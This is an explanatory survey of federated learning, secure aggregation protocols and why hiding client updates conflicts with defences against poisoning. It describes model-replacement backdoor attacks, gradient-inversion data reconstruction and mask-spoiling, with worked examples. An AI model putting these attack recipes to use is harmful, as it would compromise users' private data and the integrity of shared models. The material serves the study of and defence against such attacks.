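# The conflict between secure aggregation and poisoning defences in federated learning

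## Federated learning and secure aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate phones or in many separate organisations. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server combines these changes and sends out the improved model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and focused on phones, because what people type and photograph is useful for training keyboard and photo apps but is also very private.

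The changes that clients send can reveal their data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the clients' changes. But a server that cannot inspect individual changes also cannot identify one designed to sabotage the model, and researchers have since been trying to combine this privacy with a way to check contributions.

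The term "federated learning" covers two rather different settings, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical sizes for both. "Cross-device" training draws on a population of a million to ten billion phones or similar devices, of which 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. A phone may take part only once, and 5% or more of those that start a round fail to finish it. "Cross-silo" training joins perhaps 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, whose machines are almost always available. Bonawitz and colleagues worked on the cross-device setting, and most of their protocol's complexity comes from handling unreliable phones.

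### One round of federated averaging

The standard training algorithm is federated averaging. It involves K clients, where client k holds nₖ training examples. At the start of round t, the server holds the model's parameters wₜ, a list that may contain millions of numbers.

1. The server picks a random set Sₜ of clients, a fraction C of the K, and sends each of them wₜ.
2. Each selected client makes E passes over its own data by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, works out which direction of change in the parameters would reduce the error on them (the gradient), moves a little that way, and repeats. It ends with its own version of the model, wᵏ.
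3. The client sends its update, Δₖ = wᵏ − wₜ.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the model: wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σ (nₖ/n) Δₖ. The sum runs over the clients in Sₜ, and n is the number of examples they hold between them.

Take a single parameter that stands at 0.50. A client with 100 examples moves it to 0.58 and a client with 300 examples moves it to 0.46, so their updates are +0.08 and −0.04. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.08 − 0.75 × 0.04 = −0.01, and the parameter becomes 0.49. (In the original paper the clients send wᵏ and the server averages those. The arithmetic comes to the same thing, because the weights add up to one.)

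In federated SGD, the simplest variant, each client takes one gradient step on all its data, so its update is the gradient multiplied by a constant. McMahan and colleagues found that doing more computation on each client before averaging cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters a great deal when the clients are phones on home wi-fi.

Secure aggregation is possible because step 4 never uses an individual update. If each client submits nₖΔₖ and nₖ, the server can compute the result from only two sums, dividing the total of nₖΔₖ by the total of nₖ.

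### What a single update gives away

McMahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that some updates expose exactly which words a person has typed. This can happen because many language models have one table for reading words in and another for predicting them. The first table has a row of numbers for every word in the vocabulary, and training on a text changes only the rows for words that occur in it. Anyone who sees the update can therefore identify those words by checking which rows changed.

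A client's gradients can reveal the image it trained on. Suppose the first layer of a network computes z = Wx + b from an input image x, and let δ be the derivative of the error with respect to z. The gradient for W is δxᵀ and the gradient for b is δ, so dividing a row of the first by the matching entry of the second, if that entry is not zero, gives x exactly. If the client trains on a batch of images, it adds up their gradients, and the same division gives a blend of the images.

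That blending used to be a fair defence. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered only about half of a batch of 100 from a single round, even when the attacker fully controlled the network's parameters. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) does much better with an idea from erasure-correcting codes, where each item recovered helps to uncover the next. An attacker who only observes an honestly trained network recovers 94–100% of batches of up to 128 images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, along with their labels. This result applies to federated SGD, where the server receives a clean gradient; a client that takes many local steps sends less direct information. Still, individual updates give a server plenty of information for reconstructing data, and *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024)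 points out that basic federated learning does nothing to stop a dishonest provider from logging them.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary client who follows the rules can recover other clients' private sentences. The attacker compares the model before and after a round to get the average update, then removes its own share to get the average of everyone else's. The attack guesses sentences, checks each guess against that average, subtracts the ones it confirms and repeats. With four clients contributing 32 sentences each, it recovered 100 of the 128 word for word, with no false positives. Its best recovery rate on any aggregate too large for earlier methods was 80.2%. Secure aggregation does not prevent this attack, because it hides individual updates and the attacker needs only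 the aggregate. However, recovery fell towards zero on very large aggregates, and random noise stopped the attack at every level tested. The full method also works only on one family of language-model designs.

### Curious servers and malicious clients

Cryptographers sort the parties to a protocol by how far they might misbehave. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by sending false messages.

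A semi-honest server can only study the updates it receives, while a malicious server can also tamper with the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on inverting the gradients of transformer models, treats the semi-honest server as the more realistic case, partly because clients who can audit the model might catch tampering. Even under secure aggregation, where the server receives only a sum of the updates, a malicious server can extract chosen clients' inputs by sending them specially crafted models. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), a paper on checking clients' inputs under secure aggregation, describes a remedy in which clients compare hashes, or short fingerprints, of the models they received before continuing.

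A malicious client usually aims to damage the model. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack, or backdoor, causes errors on inputs the attacker chooses while the model performs well on everything else. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier learns to label green cars as birds. The attacker can alter the training data, or skip training and construct the update directly, for instance by scaling it up until it outweighs the honest clients' updates.

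Clients have reason to hide their updates from a server they don't trust, but the threat from other clients is a reason to inspect those updates.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation is a special case of secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond the agreed output. General MPC methods can compute any function, but they are often too slow for practical use. Secure aggregation only needs a sum, which is simple enough to compute with a specialised method.

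In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. The client with the lower index adds the mask to its input, and the other client subtracts it. All arithmetic is modulo some number R, so results wrap round to 0 on reaching R. For example, with three clients and R = 100, clients 1 and 2 might share the mask 41, clients 1 and 3 the mask 65, and clients 2 and 3 the mask 88.

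| Client | Input | Masks | Total | Sends (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | + 41 + 65 | 118 | 18 |
| 2 | 7 | − 41 + 88 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 30 | − 65 − 88 | −123 | 77 |

The server adds 18, 54 and 77 to get 149, which is 49 modulo 100. This equals the sum of the clients' inputs, 12 + 7 + 30, because each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server learns nothing about client 1's input from the 18 alone, because for any input from 0 to 99, some combination of masks would produce 18.

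In practice, an update is a long vector of decimal fractions. Clients round each entry to a whole number, mask it separately, and use an R large enough that the true sum never wraps around.

Each pair of clients agrees on a short seed, because the traffic from exchanging full-length random vectors between every pair would be impractical. Both clients then use a pseudorandom generator to expand the seed into a mask of the required length. They agree on the seed by Diffie–Hellman key agreement. Each client publishes a public key and keeps a secret one, and either member of a pair can compute the seed from its own secret key and the other's public key. The server relays the public keys but cannot work out the seeds from them.

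### When a client drops out

Suppose client 3 runs out of battery before it sends anything. The server holds 18 + 54 = 72, but the two remaining inputs add up to 19. The masks that clients 1 and 2 share with client 3 have not cancelled, so they still add 65 + 88 = 153, or 53 modulo 100, to the total.

The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for those two seeds. But one of them might drop out before answering, which would require another round of requests, and this could repeat for as many rounds as there are clients. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this with secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces so that any t of them reveal it and fewer than t reveal nothing. For t = 2, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. To share the number 5 modulo 11, a client picks a random slope, say 3, and hands out the heights of the line at 1, 2 and 3, which are 8,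 0 and 3. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is equally consistent with every possible secret. Larger thresholds use curves of higher degree.

Before sending an update, each client splits the secret key that generates its masks into shares and gives one to every other client. If client 3 then drops out, the server collects t shares of its key and recomputes the masks 65 and 88. These add up to 53 modulo 100, so the server subtracts 53 from 72 to get 19.

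This creates a new danger if client 3 was only slow. If its 77 arrives after the server has rebuilt the masks, the server computes 77 + 65 + 88 = 230 and recovers the client's input, 30. A malicious server could do the same without a slow client by falsely claiming that client 3 had dropped out.

The fix is a second mask, which each client picks alone and also splits into shares. If client 3 picks 20, it sends 97 instead of 77, and a server that removes the shared masks is left with 50, which is the update plus the private mask. For each client, the server may then ask the survivors for shares of either the masking key, if the client dropped out, or the private mask, if its update arrived. An honest client never hands over shares of both for the same client.

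The whole protocol takes four exchanges:

1. Clients send each other their public keys by way of the server.
2. Each client splits its masking key and the seed of its private mask into shares, encrypts every share for its recipient, and sends them through the server.
3. Each client sends its doubly masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived, and the surviving clients return the appropriate shares. With t replies the server can remove every leftover mask.

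Bonawitz and colleagues prove that if a semi-honest server and fewer than t clients pool everything they saw, they learn only the sum of the other clients' inputs. If every client but one colludes with the server, that sum is the remaining client's input, and no protocol that outputs a sum can prevent this. If fewer than t clients deliver an update, the server gets no sum.

A malicious server can also tell half the clients that client 3 dropped out and the other half that it did not, and so collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, the stronger version of the protocol adds an exchange in which clients sign the list of survivors they received and check one another's signatures before releasing any shares. It also needs a trusted register of clients' keys, because otherwise the server could invent many fake clients and group a real one with them.

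### What the masking costs

Secure aggregation has a modest communication overhead. For 1,024 clients and vectors of about a million 16-bit entries, Bonawitz and colleagues report 1.73 times the traffic of sending the data unprotected. The main weakness is computation, because each client must generate a full-length mask for every other client, and the server must rebuild masks for every client that drops out.

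*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) showed that each client needs to share masks with only a few neighbours, whose number grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. Among 10,000 clients, each one communicates with about 300 others (3%) and is still guaranteed that the server added its input to those of at least 5,000 others, even if up to 5% of clients are corrupt and another 5% drop out. Against a semi-honest server, the scheme can handle a billion clients with the same overhead per client as the 2017 protocol has with a thousand.

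Each of the hundreds or thousands of rounds in a training run still needed its own setup, because clients cannot use the same masks twice. If they did, the server could subtract one round's message from the next and see exactly how a client's update had changed. *Flamingo* (2023) presents a single-server system that supports a full training session without repeating the setup.

### Proving things about hidden numbers

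These protocols don't restrict what a client submits. A client can mask 12 or 12,000,000, and the server receives a random-looking number either way. Two further tools can constrain an input without revealing it to the server.

A commitment is a value that fixes a secret number without revealing it, so the sender cannot change the number later. A zero-knowledge proof lets the sender convince a verifier that a statement about a secret is true without revealing anything else about the secret. A client could, for example, commit to its update and then prove that every entry lies between −100 and 100. The client must also show that the update it committed to is the same one it masked, which is much of the difficulty.

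### Where secure aggregation is in use

Google runs the best-documented deployments, and Gboard, its phone keyboard, is the main one. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes a multi-year effort to bring federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy to the keyboard's users. Differential privacy uses random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect the output. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) covers combining secure aggregation with a differentially private training algorithm. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), more than 30 Gboard language models, launched in at least 15 countries, were trained using federated learning with differential privacy, though the figure does not separate out those that also used secure aggregation.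 Gboard was still using federated learning in July 2025, when Xu and Zhang's *Synthetic and federated* described combining it with synthetic data. The ACORN paper by Bell and colleagues puts the minimum number of clients per sum at between 100 and 10,000, depending on the application.

Google has deployed two generations of these protocols at scale. Wider use was difficult because phones had to stay online through several exchanges. In *Willow*, Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) proposed a design in which each contributing client sends a single message whenever it is ready, without waiting for other participants.

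In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, announced a Google system that also needs only one message from each device. It combines a new secure aggregation protocol with trusted execution environments, which are processor features that isolate running code from the machine's owner and can prove to outsiders which code is running. Their example involves gathering statistics rather than training a model. The developers of SafetyCore, the Android component that helps shield users from unwanted content, need to know how well it works across many phones. Google already used trusted hardware for such statistics. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes a service in which outsiders can inspect all the server software that affects privacy, although its guarantees depend on the processors working correctly.

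## Why hiding updates disables most poisoning defences

The argument that secure aggregation and poisoning defences conflict has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One malicious client can move an average arbitrarily far.
2. Poisoning defences work by comparing, measuring or discarding individual client updates.
3. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of those updates.
4. So the server cannot run the defences.

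The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 explains why it matters, since without it there would be much less to defend against. *FORTA* (2025), a paper on one attempted solution, states the conflict in a phrase: "Byzantine resilience requires visibility into updates". ("Byzantine" is this literature's word for participants who may behave arbitrarily, including maliciously.)

### One client can replace the model

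The proof of premise 1 takes one line. Suppose the server combines n updates V₁, …, Vₙ into a weighted sum λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where none of the weights is zero. If client n wants the result to be some vector U, it sends

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and everything except U cancels. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this as a lemma. It covers every fixed choice of weights, so the server can't solve the problem by weighting clients more cleverly in advance.

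That attacker has to know what everyone else is sending, which is a lot to ask. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can manage without this knowledge. In their version of federated averaging the server computes

G′ = G + (η/n) Σ (Lᵢ − G)

where G is the current model, Lᵢ is the model that client i trained, n is the number of clients in the whole population, and η is a learning rate that the server sets. The sum runs over the clients in the round. The attacker trains a model X that does the ordinary task well but also contains a backdoor, and sends the update X − G multiplied by n/η. The server multiplies this by η/n, the two factors cancel, and the new model is X plus whatever the honest clients contributed. Late in training the honest updates mostly cancel each other out, so the attacker can ignore them.

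Their image experiment had 100 clients, 10 of whom took part in each round, and η was 1, so the factor was 100. Say a parameter stands at 0.50 and the attacker wants it at 0.53. The attacker sends 100 × 0.03 = 3.00. If the nine honest updates add up to 0.02, the server computes 0.50 + (3.00 + 0.02)/100 = 0.5302. (If the server divided by the ten clients in the round instead of all 100, a factor of 10 would be enough.)

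The backdoor made the classifier label cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a vertically striped wall. One malicious update in one round raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest clients continued training. Poisoning the attacker's training data without scaling the update failed to introduce the backdoor in a single round. Over 100 rounds, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well by model replacement as one with 20% did by data poisoning. Smaller scaling factors also gave high backdoor accuracy, so the exact factor isn't critical. An attacker who doesn't know n or η can find a factor that works by raising it from round to round.

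In *RoFL*, Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) got the same single-round result with a scaling factor of 100 on the same image collection and 30 on handwritten digits. Because the attack depends on scaling, limiting the size of each update can stop it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote that secure aggregation makes their attack easier, because the server can neither spot an anomalous update nor trace it to a client. Detecting anomalies is "provably impossible", in their words, unless the protocol builds detection into the aggregation itself, and they called doing that securely and efficiently a difficult open problem. They also argued that detection would fail even if the server could see everything. An attacker who knows the detector can train the malicious model to minimise

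α × (classification error) + (1 − α) × (how anomalous the model looks to the detector)

and honest clients' data varies so much that their updates are widely scattered, which leaves plenty of room to hide. If they are right about this, secure aggregation costs the server less than the argument suggests, because it only takes away defences that didn't work anyway.

### What the defences compute

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, replaces the average with the one update closest to its neighbours. Suppose at most f of the n updates are malicious. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, then picks the update with the lowest score. This requires 2f + 2 < n. The score counts only near neighbours because otherwise some attackers could send extreme updates to shift the centre of the whole group, and another could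 get its update picked by placing it at the new centre. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of picking one.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter. For the trimmed mean, the server sorts each parameter's values, discards a fraction β at each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proved that for strongly convex problems the trimmed mean's error shrinks about as fast as any method's could, provided that all clients draw their data from the same distribution.

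Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, judge clients against a trusted reference rather than against one another. The server collects a small clean dataset, of perhaps 100 examples, and trains on it to get its own update g₀. The trust score of client i's update gᵢ is

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀)), with cos(gᵢ, g₀) = ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales all the updates to the length of g₀ and averages them, weighted by their trust scores.

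A sum is not enough to compute any of these. Take a single parameter and two rounds of five clients, with rules set to tolerate one malicious client:

| | Round A | Round B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' values | 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 39 |
| Sum | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 10 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean (one value off each end) | 10 | 3.33 |
| Krum | 10 | 2 |

Under secure aggregation, the server receives 50 in both rounds, so any calculation it performs on that number gives the same answer both times, even though the correct answers differ. Computing the median or the trimmed mean requires sorting the individual values, and Krum requires the distances between them.

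Trust scores have the same problem, even though the server knows g₀. Let g₀ be (1, 0). If two clients both send (1, 0), the sum is (2, 0), each client scores 1, and the rule returns (1, 0). If they send (3, 4) and (−1, −4), the sum is still (2, 0), but the first client scores 0.6 and the second scores 0, so the rule returns (0.6, 0.8). From the sum, the server can compute the total of the clients' dot products with g₀. But it can't carry out the steps that limit an attacker, which are dividing each dot product by the length of that client's update and setting negative ones to zero.

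Other well-known defences also need to see individual updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists several, including FoolsGold, which uses similarities between updates to catch one attacker posing as many clients, and FLDetector, which checks whether each client's updates are consistent with its earlier ones. FLDetector therefore needs individual updates from many rounds. According to *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026), researchers typically design robust rules without regard to privacy and assume access to raw or lightly processed updates.

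So premise 2 holds for most published defences, though the server may not lose much without them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier. Honest updates were so scattered that an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of the 1,000 participants could submit an unscaled model close to the current one, and Krum would very probably select it. Median aggregation cut a word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% when nobody was attacking. Cao and colleagues report an attack that raised the error rate of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 0.10 to 0.90.

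On the other hand, their own rule kept the error rate at 0.04 when 60% of clients were malicious and used an attack tailored to that rule. The attack was untargeted, so the result doesn't refute the claim that a careful backdoor can evade a detector, but it does show that access to individual updates can help a defence greatly.

Even with full access to the updates, any rule can limit an attacker's influence only so far. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It measures a rule's robustness as the worst-case ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest clients' average to the variance of the honest updates. This ratio is infinite for the plain average, and for every rule it is at least f/(n − 2f), where f of the n clients are malicious, or 0.125 with 10 malicious clients out of 100.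 An attacker can therefore cause more error when the honest clients' updates differ more from one another.

### What the server can still do with the sum

The server still receives a new model every round and can test it on held-out data. This works reasonably well against untargeted attacks, which Lycklama and colleagues regard mainly as a threat to availability, because the tests eventually show that accuracy has stopped improving. Backdoors are harder to detect because they have little effect on accuracy on ordinary inputs, and only the attacker knows which inputs trigger them.

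*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) instead looks for side effects, on the assumption that a new backdoor will change the model's mistakes on one or a few classes. For each class, a validator compares how often the new and previous models misclassify images from that class and how often they wrongly assign other images to it. If the pattern of changes is an outlier compared with those of recently accepted models, the validator votes to reject the new model. With enough such votes, the server discards it and returns to the previous one.

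Either the server or a random set of clients can validate models, and clients do it better. On CIFAR-10, the image dataset Bagdasaryan and colleagues used, the server alone wrongly rejected 11–19% of clean models with a history of 10 or 20 accepted models, while ten voting clients wrongly rejected 0–4.3%. With a history of 20, the method caught every backdoor in the main tests, but with 10 it missed every backdoor on a set of handwritten characters. The researchers chose the history length using these same results, so the method might do worse on a new task. Against an attacker who had checked the malicious update on their own validation data, the server alone missed a third of the backdoors in two of three set-ups, while clients and server together missed none.

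BaFFLe is a counterexample, at least for backdoors with visible side effects, to Bagdasaryan and colleagues' earlier claim that under secure aggregation there is no way to detect that an aggregate includes a malicious model. But it gives attackers a new opening, because malicious validators can lie. The number of votes needed for rejection must be more than the number of malicious validators and no more than the number of honest ones. With three malicious validators out of ten, the threshold must be between four and seven votes, and in practice the range is narrower because some honest clients lack the data to judge.

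The server can also clip the aggregate, scaling it down whenever its length exceeds a limit. This restricts how far the model moves in one round, and an unusually long aggregate can signal an attack. But clipping leaves the aggregate's direction unchanged. If the attacker contributes 3.00 and the honest clients together contribute 0.02, clipping the aggregate from 3.02 to 0.302 shrinks both contributions tenfold, so the attacker still accounts for over 99% of the result. An attacker can also attack again in later rounds, or scale up its update by less so that the aggregate stays under the limit.

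Rolling back to an earlier model undoes the damage, along with the honest clients' work since then, but only after some other method has detected the attack. If someone finds a backdoor 200 rounds after it was inserted, the server has to discard those 200 rounds, and the attacker can then repeat the attack.

None of this identifies the culprit, because the total in round B would be 50 whichever of the five clients had sent the 39. The server knows who took part, so it could list the participants in rejected rounds and look for clients that appear repeatedly. But a phone may take part only once, and if the clients are a few hospitals that all join every round, they will all appear on the list equally often.

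### Spoiling the sum with wrong masks

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues doesn't even guarantee that the server receives a correct sum, which the discussion so far has assumed. Its stronger version guarantees privacy against parties who break the rules, but not a correct result, and a malicious client can ruin the result without crafting an update.

In the earlier example, three clients' masked inputs, 18, 54 and 77, add up to the correct total of 49 (modulo 100). Client 3 gets its 77 by subtracting the masks 65 and 88 from its input, 30. If it subtracts 23 instead of 65, it sends 30 − 23 − 88 = −81, or 19 modulo 100, and the server gets 18 + 54 + 19 = 91. The server can't tell that the 19 is wrong, because a correctly masked value looks just as random. If client 3 does this with a fresh random number for each of a million entries, the whole sum is noise.

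Sending 19 has the same effect as correctly masking an input of 72, so a proof about a client's input must also cover the masking.

The secret shares that the server uses to remove leftover masks are another weak point. A client that should split the number 5 into the shares 8, 0 and 3 (modulo 11) could hand out 8, 0 and 4 instead. The first two shares then give 5, but the first and third give 10, so the server may remove the wrong mask.

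Dekker and Erkin (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Probabilistic Range Validation*, note that private aggregation protocols usually can't guarantee a correct result if users are malicious. Karakoç, Önen and Bilgin (2021), in *Secure aggregation against malicious users*, similarly criticise existing protocols for trusting users to supply correct inputs.

Even a small share of malicious clients can affect most rounds. If 1% of clients are malicious and each round picks 100 at random, about 63% of rounds will include at least one malicious client (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 clients per round, almost every round will. Larger groups hide each client better, but they are also more likely to include an attacker.

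*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing guarantee disruption resistance, meaning that malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within a permitted range. A protocol with this property stops clients from spoiling the sum with wrong masks, but they can still submit poisoned updates within the range.

### Which premise each escape route denies

- Robust rules that need only sums deny premise 2. In *SAFELearning* (2021), for instance, the server sorts clients into random subgroups and compares the subgroups' sums.
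- Proofs of bounded norms deny premise 1. In the ACORN system of Bell and colleagues, clients prove that their hidden updates are within a size limit, so none can move the average very far.
- Differential privacy also denies premise 1, by clipping each client's update and adding noise.
- Computing robust rules under encryption denies premise 3, because the protocol computes something other than a plain sum. FORTA's approach is to filter out updates by their distances from one another without showing the server the updates themselves.
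- Splitting the check between two servers denies premise 3 as well. Neither server can read an update, but together they can check it.
- Trusted hardware denies premise 3 by letting isolated code inspect individual updates that the server's operator can't read. *CrowdGuard* (2022) describes a system in which clients test one another's models inside such hardware and vote on which to exclude.

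## Robust rules that need only sums of updates

Secure aggregation gives the server a sum, but the server can request several sums in a round, or sums of something other than plain updates. It can sum the updates within small groups of clients and compare the group sums, or approximate a robust average through a series of weighted sums. Neither method changes the cryptography, so anyone who has already deployed secure aggregation can keep their existing protocol.

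### Comparing groups instead of clients

Suppose six clients have the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 39, and the last client is malicious. The average is 9. If the server instead pairs the clients at random as (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, 39) and runs secure aggregation separately in each pair, it learns three averages, 3, 3 and 21, whose median is 3. This limits the attacker without showing the server anyone's value, but each client's value is now averaged with only one other instead of five.

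Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021) turned this idea into a framework called SHARE in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*.

1. The server assigns the clients at random to clusters of m.
2. Secure aggregation within each cluster gives the server that cluster's average.
3. The server applies a robust rule to the cluster averages. This can be the trimmed mean or Krum, or a rule like Zeno++, which scores each average by how far it should reduce the error on clean data that the server holds, less a penalty for length.
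4. The server can repeat all this R times with the same updates in new clusters, and average the results.

The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which every malicious client lands in a different cluster and corrupts that cluster's average. A rule that tolerates q₀ malicious clients when applied to individual updates therefore tolerates only q₀/m when applied to averages over clusters of m clients. For example, if a rule tolerates 24 bad updates out of 60, then with clusters of three it tolerates 8 bad averages out of 20, and therefore only 8 malicious clients.

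The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and 60 clients, 12 of them malicious. The attackers changed each label d to 9 − d and trained as normal. With clusters of three, training converged under the trimmed mean and Krum, but with larger clusters accuracy fell and training began to diverge. Zeno++ matched the accuracy of an attack-free run at every cluster size tested.

Velicheti and colleagues credit the trimmed mean's success to their guarantee. They set it to discard two-thirds of its inputs, count that as a tolerance of 40 clients out of 60, and point out that 40/3 is more than 12. This count is too generous, because twelve malicious clients in twelve different clusters would spoil 12 of the 20 averages, and a rule that uses only the averages can't distinguish a dishonest majority from an honest one. Even random assignment would leave only about half the clusters without a malicious client.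 The trimmed mean probably succeeded because label flipping is a mild attack. For a stronger attack, in which the attackers colluded to send a reversed and enlarged update, the researchers reduced the number of attackers to three for the trimmed mean and Krum.

Zeno++ doesn't need a clean majority, because it checks each average against the server's own data. In these experiments that data was a 5% sample of the training set. A server may not have such a sample if federated learning is being used to keep the data on people's phones.

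### How large a group can be

If a fraction a of clients is malicious and the server forms groups at random from a large population, the probability that a group of m clients contains no malicious ones is (1 − a)ᵐ.

| Group size | 1% malicious | 5% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 51% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 11% |
| 14 | 87% | 49% | 4% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | under 0.01% |
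| 69 | 50% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

If 5% of clients are malicious, more than half the groups contain an attacker once the group size m reaches 14. If 1% are malicious, this happens at m = 69. The limit on m is roughly 0.69/a, where a is the share of malicious clients, so halving that share doubles the group size the server can use.

A group containing one malicious client is as harmful as that client would be without grouping. In a group of ten, the attacker can multiply its update by ten, which moves the group's average by the full size of the original update.

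Those limits are also optimistic, because the number of contaminated groups varies from round to round. With 200 clients in groups of ten and 5% malicious, 40% of groups are contaminated on average, but in about 13% of rounds a majority are. For a robust rule to hold over hundreds of rounds, the server has to use smaller groups than the table suggests.

Privacy, by contrast, favours larger groups. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a bound for a related design in which each group has its own model. A server that sees an update from a group of K clients can identify the sender with probability at most 1/K, which is 7% for a group of 14 and 33% for a group of three. The bound assumes that the members' updates are statistically indistinguishable, so the probability can be higher for very small groups or clients with unusual data.

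Existing deployments set minimums of between 100 and 10,000 clients per sum, far larger than these groups. With groups of 100, a server can keep half of them free of malicious clients only if fewer than 0.7% of all clients are malicious. For groups of 10,000, the limit is 0.007%, or about one client in 14,000. Grouping therefore suits a service that expects very few attackers, or one whose clients will accept much less privacy than secure aggregation usually gives them.

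Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) derive a similar limit theoretically in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*. They call the groups buckets and apply rules that look for directions in which the bucket averages have suspiciously high variance. For N clients, their theorem uses 2aN + log(1/δ) buckets, where a is the fraction of clients that are malicious and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Each bucket then holds at most about 1/(2a) clients, which is 50 if 1% of clients are malicious and 10 if 5% are. About 60% of buckets of that size contain no malicious clients.

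With that many buckets, and for strongly convex problems, the final error is at most of the order of

(σ/√s) × (√a + √(d/N))

up to a logarithmic factor, where σ bounds the spread of the gradients, s is the number of examples per client and d is the number of parameters. No method can do better by more than that factor. The first term doesn't shrink as more clients join, so a fixed share of attackers always does some damage. The theorem also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and it leaves open what share of malicious clients would break the method.

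Their experiments are less encouraging. They used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and two datasets of small images. Two rules did well under every attack when applied to individual updates but worse when applied to buckets, and the researchers suspect that bucketing lowers the share of attackers the rules can withstand. Only the bucketed versions are compatible with secure aggregation. With 20% of clients malicious, the theorem also limits buckets to two or three clients.

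Averaging can help robust rules when clients hold different kinds of data. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022) shows that existing robust rules can fail to converge on such data even with no attackers, because honest updates look like outliers. Bucket averages resemble one another more closely than single updates do, and several rules that fail alone become provably robust after a bucketing step. Velicheti and colleagues similarly found that when each client had images from only two classes, Krum and the median failed alone but did better inside SHARE as the number of regroupings grew.

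### Regrouping and overlapping groups

When the server discards a group that contains an attacker, it also discards the honest clients' updates in that group. SHARE therefore regroups the same updates several times within a round, so an honest client that shares a group with an attacker in one grouping may not in another. In tests with Zeno++, regrouping raised accuracy when there were many attackers or the groups were large.

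It also undermines the privacy the groups were supposed to provide. Suppose four clients hold the values 5, 1, 2 and 8. If they are paired in three different ways, the server learns, among other sums, that the values of clients 1 and 2 add up to 6, those of clients 1 and 3 to 7, and those of clients 2 and 3 to 3. It can then calculate client 1's value as (6 + 7 − 3)/2 = 5.

Velicheti and colleagues note that the server needs at least m regroupings to work out every update, so a designer can prevent this by using fewer. Most of their own experiments used m or more. Several regrouped 60 clients ten times in clusters of three, which gives the server 200 averages of 60 unknown updates, almost certainly enough to solve for all of them. Every client also has to upload its masked update again for each regrouping, so ten regroupings mean ten times the upload.

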